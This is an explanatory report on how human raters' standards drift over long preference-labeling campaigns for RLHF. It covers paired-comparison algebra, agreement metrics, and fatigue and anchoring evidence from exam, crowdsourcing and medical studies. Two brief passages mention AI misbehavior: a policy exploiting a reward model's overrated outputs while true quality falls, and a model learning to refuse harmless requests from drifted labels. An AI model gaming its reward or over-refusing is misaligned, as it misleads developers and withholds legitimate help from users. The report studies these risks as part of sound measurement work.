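# Drift in Human Raters' Judgments over Long Preference-Labeling Campaigns

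## What rater drift is and where it can enter preference data

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how a person or group would judge the same items. Exam boards have long tried to control it, because an essay's mark should not depend on when an examiner scores it. Educational measurement specialists call it differential rater functioning over time. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009), which uses scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, offers statistical indices for finding examiners whose standards change.

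AI developers face the same problem. They pay people to compare the outputs of language models, often for weeks or months, and train later models on those choices. This report calls these people raters, and calls the full set of labels from a pool of raters a labeling campaign. The labels usually arrive in batches. If the raters reward different things in month three than in month one, the campaign mixes two standards, and ordinary training does not separate them.

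### The path of one label

Suppose a user writes, "My bread came out flat. What went wrong?" and a language model produces two outputs. Output A correctly gives old yeast as the cause, in two dry sentences. Output B offers sympathy and encouragement to try again, but its explanation is only partly right. A rater reads both with the developer's instructions in mind and picks A. That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs to the same prompt a rater judged better.

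The record is thin. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, list what an analyst typically has: the prompt, the outputs, the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Time on task, breaks and the material the rater saw earlier are usually missing. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that these labels feed.)

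Developers use the labels to train a reward model that tends to score chosen outputs above rejected ones. They then train the language model to write outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model replaces the rater in this stage, so a quirk in the labels can reach the finished model, and optimization can amplify it.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, describes it as the backbone of reward modeling. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $A$ and $B$ with scores $r$:

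$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The score $r$ depends only on the prompt and the output, not on the rater or the week. Fitting this formula to a whole campaign therefore assumes that all the labels reflect one stable preference and that any departure from it is noise, which averages out as labels accumulate. Lambert doubts this. He lists drift "during and after labeling", along with dependence on context and framing, among the ways real preferences violate the assumptions of utility theory. But his support comes from psychology and behavioral economics, not from measurements on a labeling campaign.

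### What a comparison cancels

To see what can move, it helps to write down how a rater might score a single output. For rater $i$ at time $t$:

$$u_{i,t}(y) = -s_{i,t} + \sum_k w_{i,t,k}\, f_k(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $s$ is severity, or how harshly the rater scores regardless of the item. Each $f_k$ is a property of the output, such as accuracy, length or warmth, and each $w_k$ is a feature weight, or how much that property counts in the rater's judgment. Rater drift is a systematic change in $s$ or any $w_k$ as $t$ increases.

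In the bread example, suppose output A has accuracy 4 and warmth 1, while output B has accuracy 3 and warmth 3. In week 1, the rater has severity 0 and weights accuracy at 1 and warmth at 0.3. The table shows what happens to the pair by week 6 under three different changes. The scores omit noise, and the probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Rater's standard | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
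|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Week 6, severity up by 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Week 6, weight on warmth up to 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Week 6, both weights halved | 2.15 | 1.95 | +0.2 | 55% |

A rater who becomes harsher takes a point off both outputs, so the comparison doesn't change. A rater who comes to care more about warmth will probably choose the other output. If half the labels on pairs like this one come from the old standard and half from the new one, A wins about 48% of the time, and the reward model learns a near tie even though no rater judged the outputs nearly equal. The change would not affect a comparison between two equally warm outputs, because the weight on warmth multiplies a difference of zero.

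Paired comparison cancels out a rater's severity, as David Andrich proved in 1978. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, follows that proof in setting out the algebra for exam scripts. Severity enters the rater's impression of both scripts, so subtracting one impression from the other removes it. Mood also cancels out if a generous mood lifts both scripts equally. Bramley adds that the raters must share, to a certain extent, the same conception of what makes a script better. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, repeat this condition in almost the same terms. Their 23 teachers and examiners compared geography essays and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97, but these were subject specialists judging answers to a single question. Raters who compare open-ended chat outputs have much more room to differ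 over what makes an output better, and to change their minds about it.

Severity strongly affects results when people score outputs one at a time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied raters who scored recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews. Two raters who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The gap was widest on latency, where a rater has to decide how long a pause is too long, and close to zero on whether the video froze. These are differences between raters, but *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) recommends comparisons over direct scores partly because one participant's scores can also vary from day to day.

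Some evidence suggests that comparisons are steadier in practice. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed with one another more often when they compared captions or images than when they rated them directly. But the researchers had first converted each person's ratings into comparisons, so a rater's constant severity could not have affected either result. The higher agreement must have another cause, perhaps less noise in the comparisons or severity that varied from one rating to the next. We can learn little about feature weights from this result.

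The last row of the table shows a different sort of change, in which all the weights shrink together. The rater still leans toward the same output but chooses it less reliably. Psychometricians call the sharpness of this response "discrimination". *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets discrimination change smoothly over the order in which a rater works, to capture learning, fatigue or adaptation. The model is for scores on a scale, but the idea applies directly to preference labels, where a loss of discrimination pushes choices toward chance without favoring any particular kind of output.

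Some labeling interfaces reintroduce a form of severity. Lambert shows one in which raters can declare a tie, and scales on which they mark how much better the winner is. Bramley describes problems with a middle category in older exam studies, where raters differed in how widely they drew "same standard". A rater who calls any gap under 0.3 a tie in week 1, and any gap under 0.5 a tie in week 6, will turn A's narrow win into a tie with no change in weights. The cancellation therefore holds for forced choices between two outputs, but not for ties, strengths of preference, or the single-output ratings that Lambert says developers often keep as well.

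### Noise, drift and learning

A rater's labels can change without drift. If a rater has a constant 60% chance of choosing output A and judges each showing independently, two showings of the same pair will get different labels 48% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this random inconsistency.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has a small example from another kind of labeling. Two raters labeled text from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and each saw 80 items a second time without being told. The first rater gave the same label to 61 of them and the second to 67. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise. The second rater changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. This rater's share of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 also rose from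 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day, but two changed repeats are too few to tell whether the rater's standard moved.

Drift shifts judgments in a particular direction. It may affect only one rater, who comes to value warmth while colleagues' standards stay the same. That rater's labels then diverge from everyone else's, but the rater's share of the work limits the harm. If someone supplies one label in fifty and their chance of choosing A falls by 25 percentage points, the pool's average rate of choosing A falls by half a point.

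The whole pool can also move together. Raters at one vendor often share policies, tools, and schedules. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that individual shifts behave like extra noise if they are independent and centered on a stable preference, but that averaging cannot remove a persistent shift in one direction. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance of choosing a certain kind of output has risen by 15 percentage points. This moves the average by 3 points, and a larger campaign only makes the estimate of that wrong average more precise. The arithmetic is sound, but their proposed cause, sustained psychological strain, remains a hypothesis for preference labeling because most of the evidence comes from content moderation. They also note that nobody has directly measured how far the judgments of RLHF raters move together.

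Developers want some changes in raters' judgments. For example, if the instructions rank accuracy far above tone and a new rater takes two weeks to absorb this, the rater will gradually give warmth less weight, and early labels will contradict later ones just as they would under drift. Lambert describes a typical contract in which goals and methods narrow over the first batches, and the buyer throws away much of that early data. The size and shape of such a change can't show that it is learning. That requires checking whether the new weights are closer to what the instructions call for, using a reference outside the raters' own labels. If the instructions are vague, there may be no clear answer, particularly under criteria drift, in which grading itself changes a rater's criteria.

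### Why agreement can stay high while the standard moves

Campaign managers usually monitor agreement, which can be measured in two ways. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label, while self-agreement is how often one rater gives an item the same label on two occasions.

Raw percentages flatter both, because people sometimes agree by luck. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

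$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the better output is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, chance agreement on a forced choice is 50%, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.64. If two raters each flag 10% of outputs as unsafe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.

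A pool of raters can drift without any loss of inter-rater agreement. Suppose the raters label 100 pairs by a common standard, and each slips at random on 10% of them. Two raters agree when both follow the standard or both slip, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the pairs. By week 6, the whole pool has come to prefer warmer outputs, and the common standard now favors the other output on 20 of the 100 pairs. The raters slip as often as before, so they still agree 82% of the time, with the same kappa of 0.64. A dashboard that tracks only agreement shows no change.

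Self-agreement across the six weeks does fall. A rater repeats the earlier label 82% of the time on the 80 unaffected pairs, but only 18% of the time on the other 20, where the labels now match only if the rater slips on exactly one of the two occasions. Overall self-agreement is about 69%, for a kappa of 0.38. A new rater who applied the week 1 standard would also agree with the pool about 69% of the time.

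*Consistency is Key* (2023) sorts labeling tasks by the same two measures, agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with themselves. When raters agree with themselves but not with each other, the likely reason is a real difference of perspective. When both kinds of agreement are low, the items are ambiguous or the work is poor. High agreement between raters with low self-agreement points to systematic errors or a change of values. A drifting pool of raters shows this last pattern, but so does a pool that has learned its instructions, so the scheme can guide interpretation but is not a test for drift.

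Researchers who code behavior from video already use self-agreement in this way. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, coders went through 30 videos twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers computed kappa between the two rounds to check for drift. On the scale they used, 0.64 counts as moderate and 0.38 as minimal. Even steady raters would probably score lower on preference labels than on video codes, since many pairs are hard to choose between. The useful comparison is therefore with the same raters' self-agreement over a day or two.

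### Going back to the raters

This matters most because developers collect labels repeatedly. A language model in training moves toward whatever its reward model scores highly, including outputs that the reward model overrates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true preference, had begun to fall. The natural remedy is to have raters label the new outputs and then retrain.

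That remedy works only to the extent that the raters' standard stays the same or changes for good reasons. If a reward model overvalues warmth, and the raters have meanwhile come to overvalue it too, the new labels will confirm the error they were collected to correct. Anyone running a campaign, or deciding whether to trust one, therefore needs to know whether a difference between early and late labels comes from the outputs or from the raters.

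Zhang and Esposito ran into this with their interviewing agent. Its raw scores were flat from March to August 2026, changing by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After they adjusted for the arrival of a stricter rater, the scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. They could make this adjustment because the two raters had scored the same batches and one of them had worked on every batch since the start. If both raters had grown more lenient together, the adjusted scores would have risen in the same way. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in the agent, so they had to assume it hadn't happened.

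## Fatigue: whether raters get worse over hours and weeks

Fatigue is the most obvious reason for a rater's labels in month three to differ from those in month one. A tired rater may choose less reliably, which is the loss of discrimination described earlier. Or the rater may save effort by relying on whatever is quickest to see, such as length, and so give that feature more weight relative to the others. Collecting more labels can compensate for less reliable choices, but not for this shift in weights.

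### Nine million annotations and almost no decline

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected workers to tire over time. They analyzed nine million annotations made for Visual Genome, a large image dataset, by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers wrote short descriptions of parts of a photograph, wrote questions and answers about a photograph, or checked whether someone else's question and answer fitted it. The work was repetitive, and the busiest 1% of description writers each spent an estimated 45 eight-hour days on it.

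The table follows workers who completed at least 100 tasks, from the start of their time on a task to the end of it.

| Task | Annotations | Campaign length | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 5.4 million | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 0.8 million | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
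| Checking questions and answers | about 2.5 million | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Workers' average accuracy hardly changed. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points, though some of that must be chance, because a limited number of tasks gives only an estimate of a worker's accuracy.

The workers may have been doing just enough to get paid, with the payment rules keeping their performance steady. Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 workers, who judged whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each set of 58 judgments included three attention checks, questions with known answers. Software accepted or rejected a worker's sets based on their score on the last 30 checks. Some workers needed 96% and others 70%, and only some workers in each group could see their score and the threshold.

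Workers under the 70% rule did more than the minimum, averaging 93.6% accuracy when they could see their score and 93.3% when they couldn't. Under the strict rule, the averages were 95.2% and 94.2%, respectively. Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The strict rule mainly changed who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their scores, 200 quit once they fell below 96%.

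Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five also predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when guessing the pool's average for everyone. Using 200 tasks and a curve that allowed for some early learning reduced the error to 1.4 points. Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters who identify good workers this way can do fewer checks.

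### How far the stability carries over

That advice would be risky in a preference-labeling campaign. Hata and colleagues counted an annotation as correct if a majority of three workers accepted it, but workers whose standards drift together will keep agreeing with each other. To guard against this, they compared the majority's verdict with their own on 1,000 items, and the two matched 98.2% of the time. Six months after the original collection, they also had three new workers vote on each of 15,000 descriptions and answers. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, so the pool's standard for a true description had stayed stable.

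The image tasks asked workers about facts, which stayed the same over time. A preference label often requires the rater to weigh accuracy against warmth, or length against clarity. The image tasks involved no such trade-offs, so how workers weighed these qualities could have changed a great deal without affecting their accuracy.

Workers' writing also became more repetitive, which the accuracy measure did not detect. The share of distinct two-word sequences in a worker's consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. For most workers the drop was small, but about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers began reusing stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. These sentences still counted as accurate because they were true. The equivalent in preference labeling might be a rater who always picks the longer output and would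 look accurate where longer outputs are usually better.

The workers in the table were also a select group. The 100-task cutoff keeps a quarter of the people who described images, 6% of those who wrote questions and under 5% of those who checked them, so anyone who tired of the work early is missing. The workers could stop whenever they liked, and Hata and colleagues think fatigue may not have shown because people rested or left when they felt tired. A rater on a vendor's fixed shift has less freedom to rest or leave.

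Exam scoring is closer to preference labeling, because it involves judging the quality of a text. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters who scored short written answers by American schoolchildren on a scale from 0 to 2. About 5% of the answers they saw already had a score from experts, and the raters could not tell which ones. This gave 644,670 comparisons with a fixed reference, which is a much better standard than the majority judgment of other raters. On a rater's first day, the average gap between the rater's score and the expert's was 0.163 points. The gap did not change meaningfully in the days that followed, and the average comparison came 16 days after the rater's first score. Some individual raters did get better over time, and others got worse.

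This is probably the best evidence that raters can judge text for weeks without getting worse. But supervisors monitored the results throughout, rechecked the work of raters who slipped, and gave them feedback, so the finding applies to closely managed raters. The raters also used a three-point scale with a rubric for each question, which leaves less to personal taste than asking which output is better.

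Smaller studies of exam raters also found that decline is not the default. Davis (2014) had 20 experienced English teachers score spoken test answers before training and in three sessions afterward, over about three weeks. *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), which describes the same study, reports that their agreement with reference scores kept rising after the training. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays each, and the effect of a first-day calibration exercise lasted for at least three days of scoring.

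### A campaign in which agreement collapsed

A much smaller campaign had the opposite result. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken in South Africa and Botswana. The students practiced on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labeled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

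Kappa in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study fell from 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Their version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, which was five, so agreement between two raters fell from about 94% of tweets to about 68%. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between batches 4 and 5. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention and doesn't show the decline.

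Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for the cause. Longer tweets were barely harder to agree on than short ones, and it made no difference whether language-detection software ranked Setswana as its first or second guess. Labeling speed didn't predict agreement either. But the students' average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches, and the increase was clearest in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" and interpret it as a loss of engagement.

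The strongest predictor was how close together in time the three students had labeled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label on a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues credit a "shared annotation context", in which people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy, read borderline cases similarly, and haven't had other sessions in between to shift their criteria. They also note that batch 5 coincided with end-of-term tests and that batch 7 overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester, which may be why the students spread their later work over so many days.

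The numbers look more like the result of three people working side by side. This is an inference, since Abdulmumin and colleagues do not discuss the possibility, and they report that each student labeled independently, without access to the others' labels. But kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap passes one minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. It is hard to see why the students' energy or criteria would change so much in a few minutes and then stay the same for the rest of the day. The second row covers only 120 tweets, however, so its figure is rough.

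Three people are also unlikely to stay within a minute of each other by accident. At 20 seconds a tweet, a student who works 5% faster than another is a minute ahead after 60 tweets. Yet all three students labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times. They most likely sat together or stayed on a call for part of the campaign, kept pace, and perhaps talked over the difficult cases, which they could do even with labels hidden on the screen.

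If the students labeled some tweets together, that could explain part of the decline in agreement. The average gap between labels was under a day in batches 1 and 2 and over 20 days in batch 7, so most of the tweets in the top row probably come from the early batches. The kappa of 0.92 would then overstate how well three independent raters agreed at the start, and part of the drop would reflect the end of joint work. Joint work probably doesn't explain all of the drop, since tweets labeled between a minute and a day apart still had higher agreement than those labeled more than a day apart. The students never relabeled their early tweets, so there is no way to tell whether any one student's judgments changed.

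Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend short labeling windows and, where feasible, live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together, to bring kappa closer to 0.98. But in a preference-labeling campaign, live sessions could make the data worse. If three raters settle their choices together, they supply one opinion instead of three, and the developer can no longer use their agreement to judge how clear the preference is.

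### Tired by the afternoon

Evidence of fatigue within a working day is stronger. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters who scored spoken answers from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The raters worked under four schedules that differed in daily hours and in how long they scored without a break. They scored about 14,000 recordings, of which 5,446 already had reference scores.

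Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate and consistent, and they also got more done. The best schedule for accuracy and consistency was a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. This suggests that a six-hour day is workable with proper breaks, and two-hour sessions are a reasonable starting point if a campaign manager has no better evidence.

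Rating accuracy can differ only slightly between day and evening shifts. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, evening raters missed the expert score by 0.012 points more than day raters did (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023), or about 7% more error. The difference may have little to do with hours spent scoring, since the evening shift was shorter, at 3.75 hours against 6.5. Raters also chose their own shifts, so the difference could come from who signs up for evening work or from what those people had been doing all day.

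A medical example shows a larger change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, where specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This drop alone doesn't show whether the radiologists became worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones or just more inclined to flag cases as diseased. A forced choice between two outputs would cancel the second kind of shift.

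Another study that Mou and colleagues use covers 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. Trainees' first drafts generally resembled the final reports after staff review less as the working day went on, though the resemblance recovered somewhat around lunch. This recovery got weaker toward the end of the week. Resemblance to the final report is only a rough measure of accuracy, but a daily decline that partly reverses around lunch looks like fatigue, and a chart of weekly averages would not show it.

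Mou and colleagues were designing software that decides when to hand a case to a human expert and can handle experts whose reliability changes. They looked for real examples in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, with ten attention checks mixed in. The workers' average accuracy was 94.9%. They compared each worker's first 100 photographs with the second 100 and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks.

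A worker with a steady 95% accuracy would show a fall that large less than once in a thousand sessions, so most of the 18 probably did change. Harder photographs can't explain the falls, because other workers stayed accurate on the same ones. But the 18 were only 0.7% of the 2,571 workers. The search also detected only large falls, so it would have missed a drop of a point or two across the whole pool.

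The paper's three example workers show what a lapse can look like. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then became much less accurate. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% between roughly the 100th and the 120th photograph, then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. Mou and colleagues chose these three because they drifted in distinct ways, so their curves don't show how common such lapses are.

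Sorting a photograph takes a moment, whereas comparing two long outputs can take several minutes of reading and checking facts. Comparing outputs probably tires people sooner, and TOEFL scoring is closer to it in effort. In preference data, fatigue within the day does the most damage when it coincides with another variable, such as the type of prompt. If a campaign always serves its coding prompts in the last hour of the shift, raters will label code when they are most tired, and the developer may conclude that people have weak preferences about code.

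### Signs of fatigue in the labeling log

Runs of one label are useful, provided that the manager knows how long they should be. A rater who judges every item on its own merits, with items in random order, will still produce runs by luck. If $p_k$ is the share of items that get label $k$, then

$$\text{expected run length} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

The released Setswana dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run expected by chance is 1.6. The students' averages of 1.7 to 1.9 in the last batches are only slightly longer. If those batches had contained few positive tweets, the expected average would have been close to 2, and fatigue would not be needed to explain the longer runs.

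Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run exceeds about 1.8. In a forced choice between two outputs that software randomly assigns to left and right, the expected run on one side is 2, so that alert would go off for nearly everyone. An attentive rater will produce about 16 runs of five or more in 500 labels. A run of ten or more should turn up about once in 1,000 labels, and a rater who produces several in an afternoon has very likely stopped reading, since the outputs' random positions mean their content can't be the reason. This test misses shortcuts based on content. A rater who always picks the longer output will produce no unusual runs, because the longer output is on the left half the time.

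Failed attention checks are more direct evidence, but they are sparse. The CIFAR-10H worker who dropped to 15% accuracy for about 20 photographs still passed nine of ten checks. With ten checks spread over 200 photographs, only about one falls in any stretch of 20. Preference labeling is slower, which makes the problem worse. If a rater makes 20 comparisons an hour and one in 20 is a check, collecting 30 checks takes 30 hours, which is far too slow to detect a single bad afternoon.

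Pooling the results of fifty such raters gives 50 checks for each hour of the shift. Over a five-day week, that makes 250 checks from the first hour and 250 from the sixth, enough to detect a fall from 95% to 88%. The manager would then know that the shift was too long, but not which raters were tired.

The checks also have to be hard enough that a tired rater could fail them. Hata and colleagues used one check that paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. That catches a worker who isn't looking at all. But a tired rater who still reads the opening lines of each output would pass the equivalent check in a preference campaign, and might get half of the close comparisons wrong.

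Faster labeling alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because people also speed up with practice. The workers who checked questions and answers for Visual Genome went from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4 without losing accuracy. The Setswana students went from about 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under 9 by batch 6. They sped up most between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was steady, and agreement collapsed in batch 5, after their pace had leveled off. They spent about the same time on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

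One contrary finding, from *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, is that the more accurate raters took longer to reach a decision. This compares different raters, so it doesn't imply that a rater who speeds up is getting worse. A manager who penalizes faster work may be penalizing raters for gaining experience.

Two outputs of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses between them after ten seconds hasn't read both. The reason may be fatigue, boredom or a bonus for volume. When times aren't that short, a faster pace is worrying if the same rater also starts to fail checks or favor one side of the screen.

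## Shifting standards and anchoring: how judgments move in alert raters

A rested rater who reads every word can still judge the same output differently in week six than in week one. The rater may have grown stricter, or may have seen so few bad outputs lately that a mediocre one now looks bad. The rater may also have learned from the work what a good answer needs. Attention checks are unlikely to catch any of these changes, as are checks for long runs of one label or short reading times.

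### Raters who grow harsher or more lenient

Exam scoring has the longest record of measuring such changes. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) tested methods for finding six patterns, in three opposite pairs. The last column of the table follows from the algebra of paired comparison and is not from that paper.

| Pattern | What happens to a rater's scores | Effect on a forced choice between two outputs |
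|---|---|---|
| Primacy or recency | They grow steadily harsher (primacy) or more lenient (recency) | None, if both outputs move equally |
| Centrality or extremism | They retreat to the middle of the scale or spread toward its ends | Little, but answers to "how much better?" shrink or grow |
| Practice or fatigue | They become more accurate or less accurate | Choices become more or less reliable |

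Wolfe, Moulder and Myford used simulated scores, so they knew which raters had drifted. They looked for the drift with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of each piece of work. The model was useful for finding the first four patterns, particularly when the shifts were moderate or large. For practice and fatigue, it had a better than even chance of catching a drifting rater only when the effect was very large.

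These methods are not well suited to preference labeling. They detect changes in severity fairly well, but a forced choice already cancels those changes. They mostly miss losses of accuracy, which still affect forced choices. An exam study that finds no fatigue with this kind of analysis is therefore weak evidence that no raters were tired.

If a real essay gets only one score, a low mark may mean a weak essay or a harsh rater. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, dealt with this by having a panel of highly experienced raters agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays. They then gave copies to the raters during live scoring, which linked raters who otherwise had no essays in common. In the 2002 exam data behind *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, some raters' accuracy changed significantly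 as scoring went on, while others began to use particular points on the scale differently. A single average for the pool could therefore hide changes that partly offset each other.

Raters' severity can also change over longer periods. The 2009 paper *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested a common remedy, estimating how strict each rater is and adjusting that rater's scores accordingly. It suggests that these estimates can lose much of their value over the following months, and that the adjustment can sometimes do harm. An adjustment that worked at first would lose its value this way only if the raters' severity had changed relative to one another.

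### Is it the examiner or the student?

Clinical exams are a good place to look for drift within a day. Medical students move through a series of short stations, and an examiner at each one scores them on a task. The examiner may watch the same task a dozen times or more in a session.

Studies disagree on whether scores drift during an exam, and in which direction. McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, followed 14 resident doctors through ten stations and found that scores rose by 0.88 percentage points with each time slot, or about eight points between the first slot and the last. Hope and Cameron found that scores in a student exam were about 3% lower in the last group than in the first. Coetzee and Monteiro (2019), in *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, examined 228 cases of an examiner scoring a station and found significant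 drift in only one, where the examiner grew harsher and one candidate's result changed as a consequence.

Coetzee and Monteiro's examiners had gone through a rigorous two-phase training, which may be why they were so steady. But finding one case in 228 doesn't prove that the other 227 examiners were steady. At the usual 5% threshold, 228 tests on perfectly steady examiners would produce about 11 false alarms. Coetzee and Monteiro probably used a stricter threshold, which would also miss small shifts.

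In all three exams, the examinees themselves may have changed. McLaughlin's residents, for example, may have improved as they went from station to station. The problem gets worse over longer periods. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) studied two years of classroom observations of 458 middle school teachers and noted that such scores can rise or fall over time because the teaching changes or because the raters do. Similarly, a developer whose model earns better ratings each month can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model has improved or the raters have changed.

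The solution is to have raters judge identical material at different times. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how testing organizations commonly do this when they reuse a question, by having raters rescore some answers from the earlier occasion. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, did it within a single exam session. In an exam at Keele University, some examiners scored videos of student performances in between live students. Different groups of examiners saw the same video at different points, so the researchers could compare early and late scores for the same performance.

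On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points when examiners saw them among the first eight performances and 18.6 when examiners saw them later. This 1.3-point difference is about a third of a standard deviation. Nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were within 1.3 points of the pass mark, so a shift of this size could change many pass/fail decisions.

The evidence is imperfect because the examiners knew which performances were videos, and only 38 of them supplied these scores. Across all the scores, including those for live students, Yeates and colleagues also found a downward trend, of 0.06 points per student, or about half a point over eight students, but it wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error on that half point runs from roughly zero to a full point, so the two results are largely compatible. Most likely, these examiners did grow slightly harsher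 over a session, and differences between live students made this hard to see.

A forced choice would probably cancel such a shift, but a label that says whether a single output is acceptable would not.

### When bad outputs become rare

Raters' standards sometimes shift because the mix of items changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had people make the same simple judgment repeatedly while one kind of item became scarce. In the standard version, people see one dot at a time, colored somewhere between blue and purple, and decide whether it is blue. At first, half the dots come from the blue end of the range. As that share falls, people begin to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

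The same shift occurred with faces and research proposals. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening, and when unethical proposals became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. Judging the proposals is the closest match to labeling model outputs, because participants had to apply an ethical standard with no clear boundary. Levari and colleagues warned some participants about the effect in advance, and instructed and paid some to resist it, but it still occurred. Instructing raters to keep their standard constant is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent drift.

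As a model steadily gets safer, raters who flag harmful outputs see fewer of them. If they respond as people did to the dots, they will start flagging outputs that they would have passed in the first month. The developer would then underestimate how much the model has improved, and a model trained on the later labels might learn to refuse harmless requests.

That prediction reverses if raters learn after each item whether they were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews work showing that people who get feedback on every dot call fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue becomes rare. Vision researchers have long known this as the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets, such as weapons in luggage or signs of cancer in scans, when those targets are rare.

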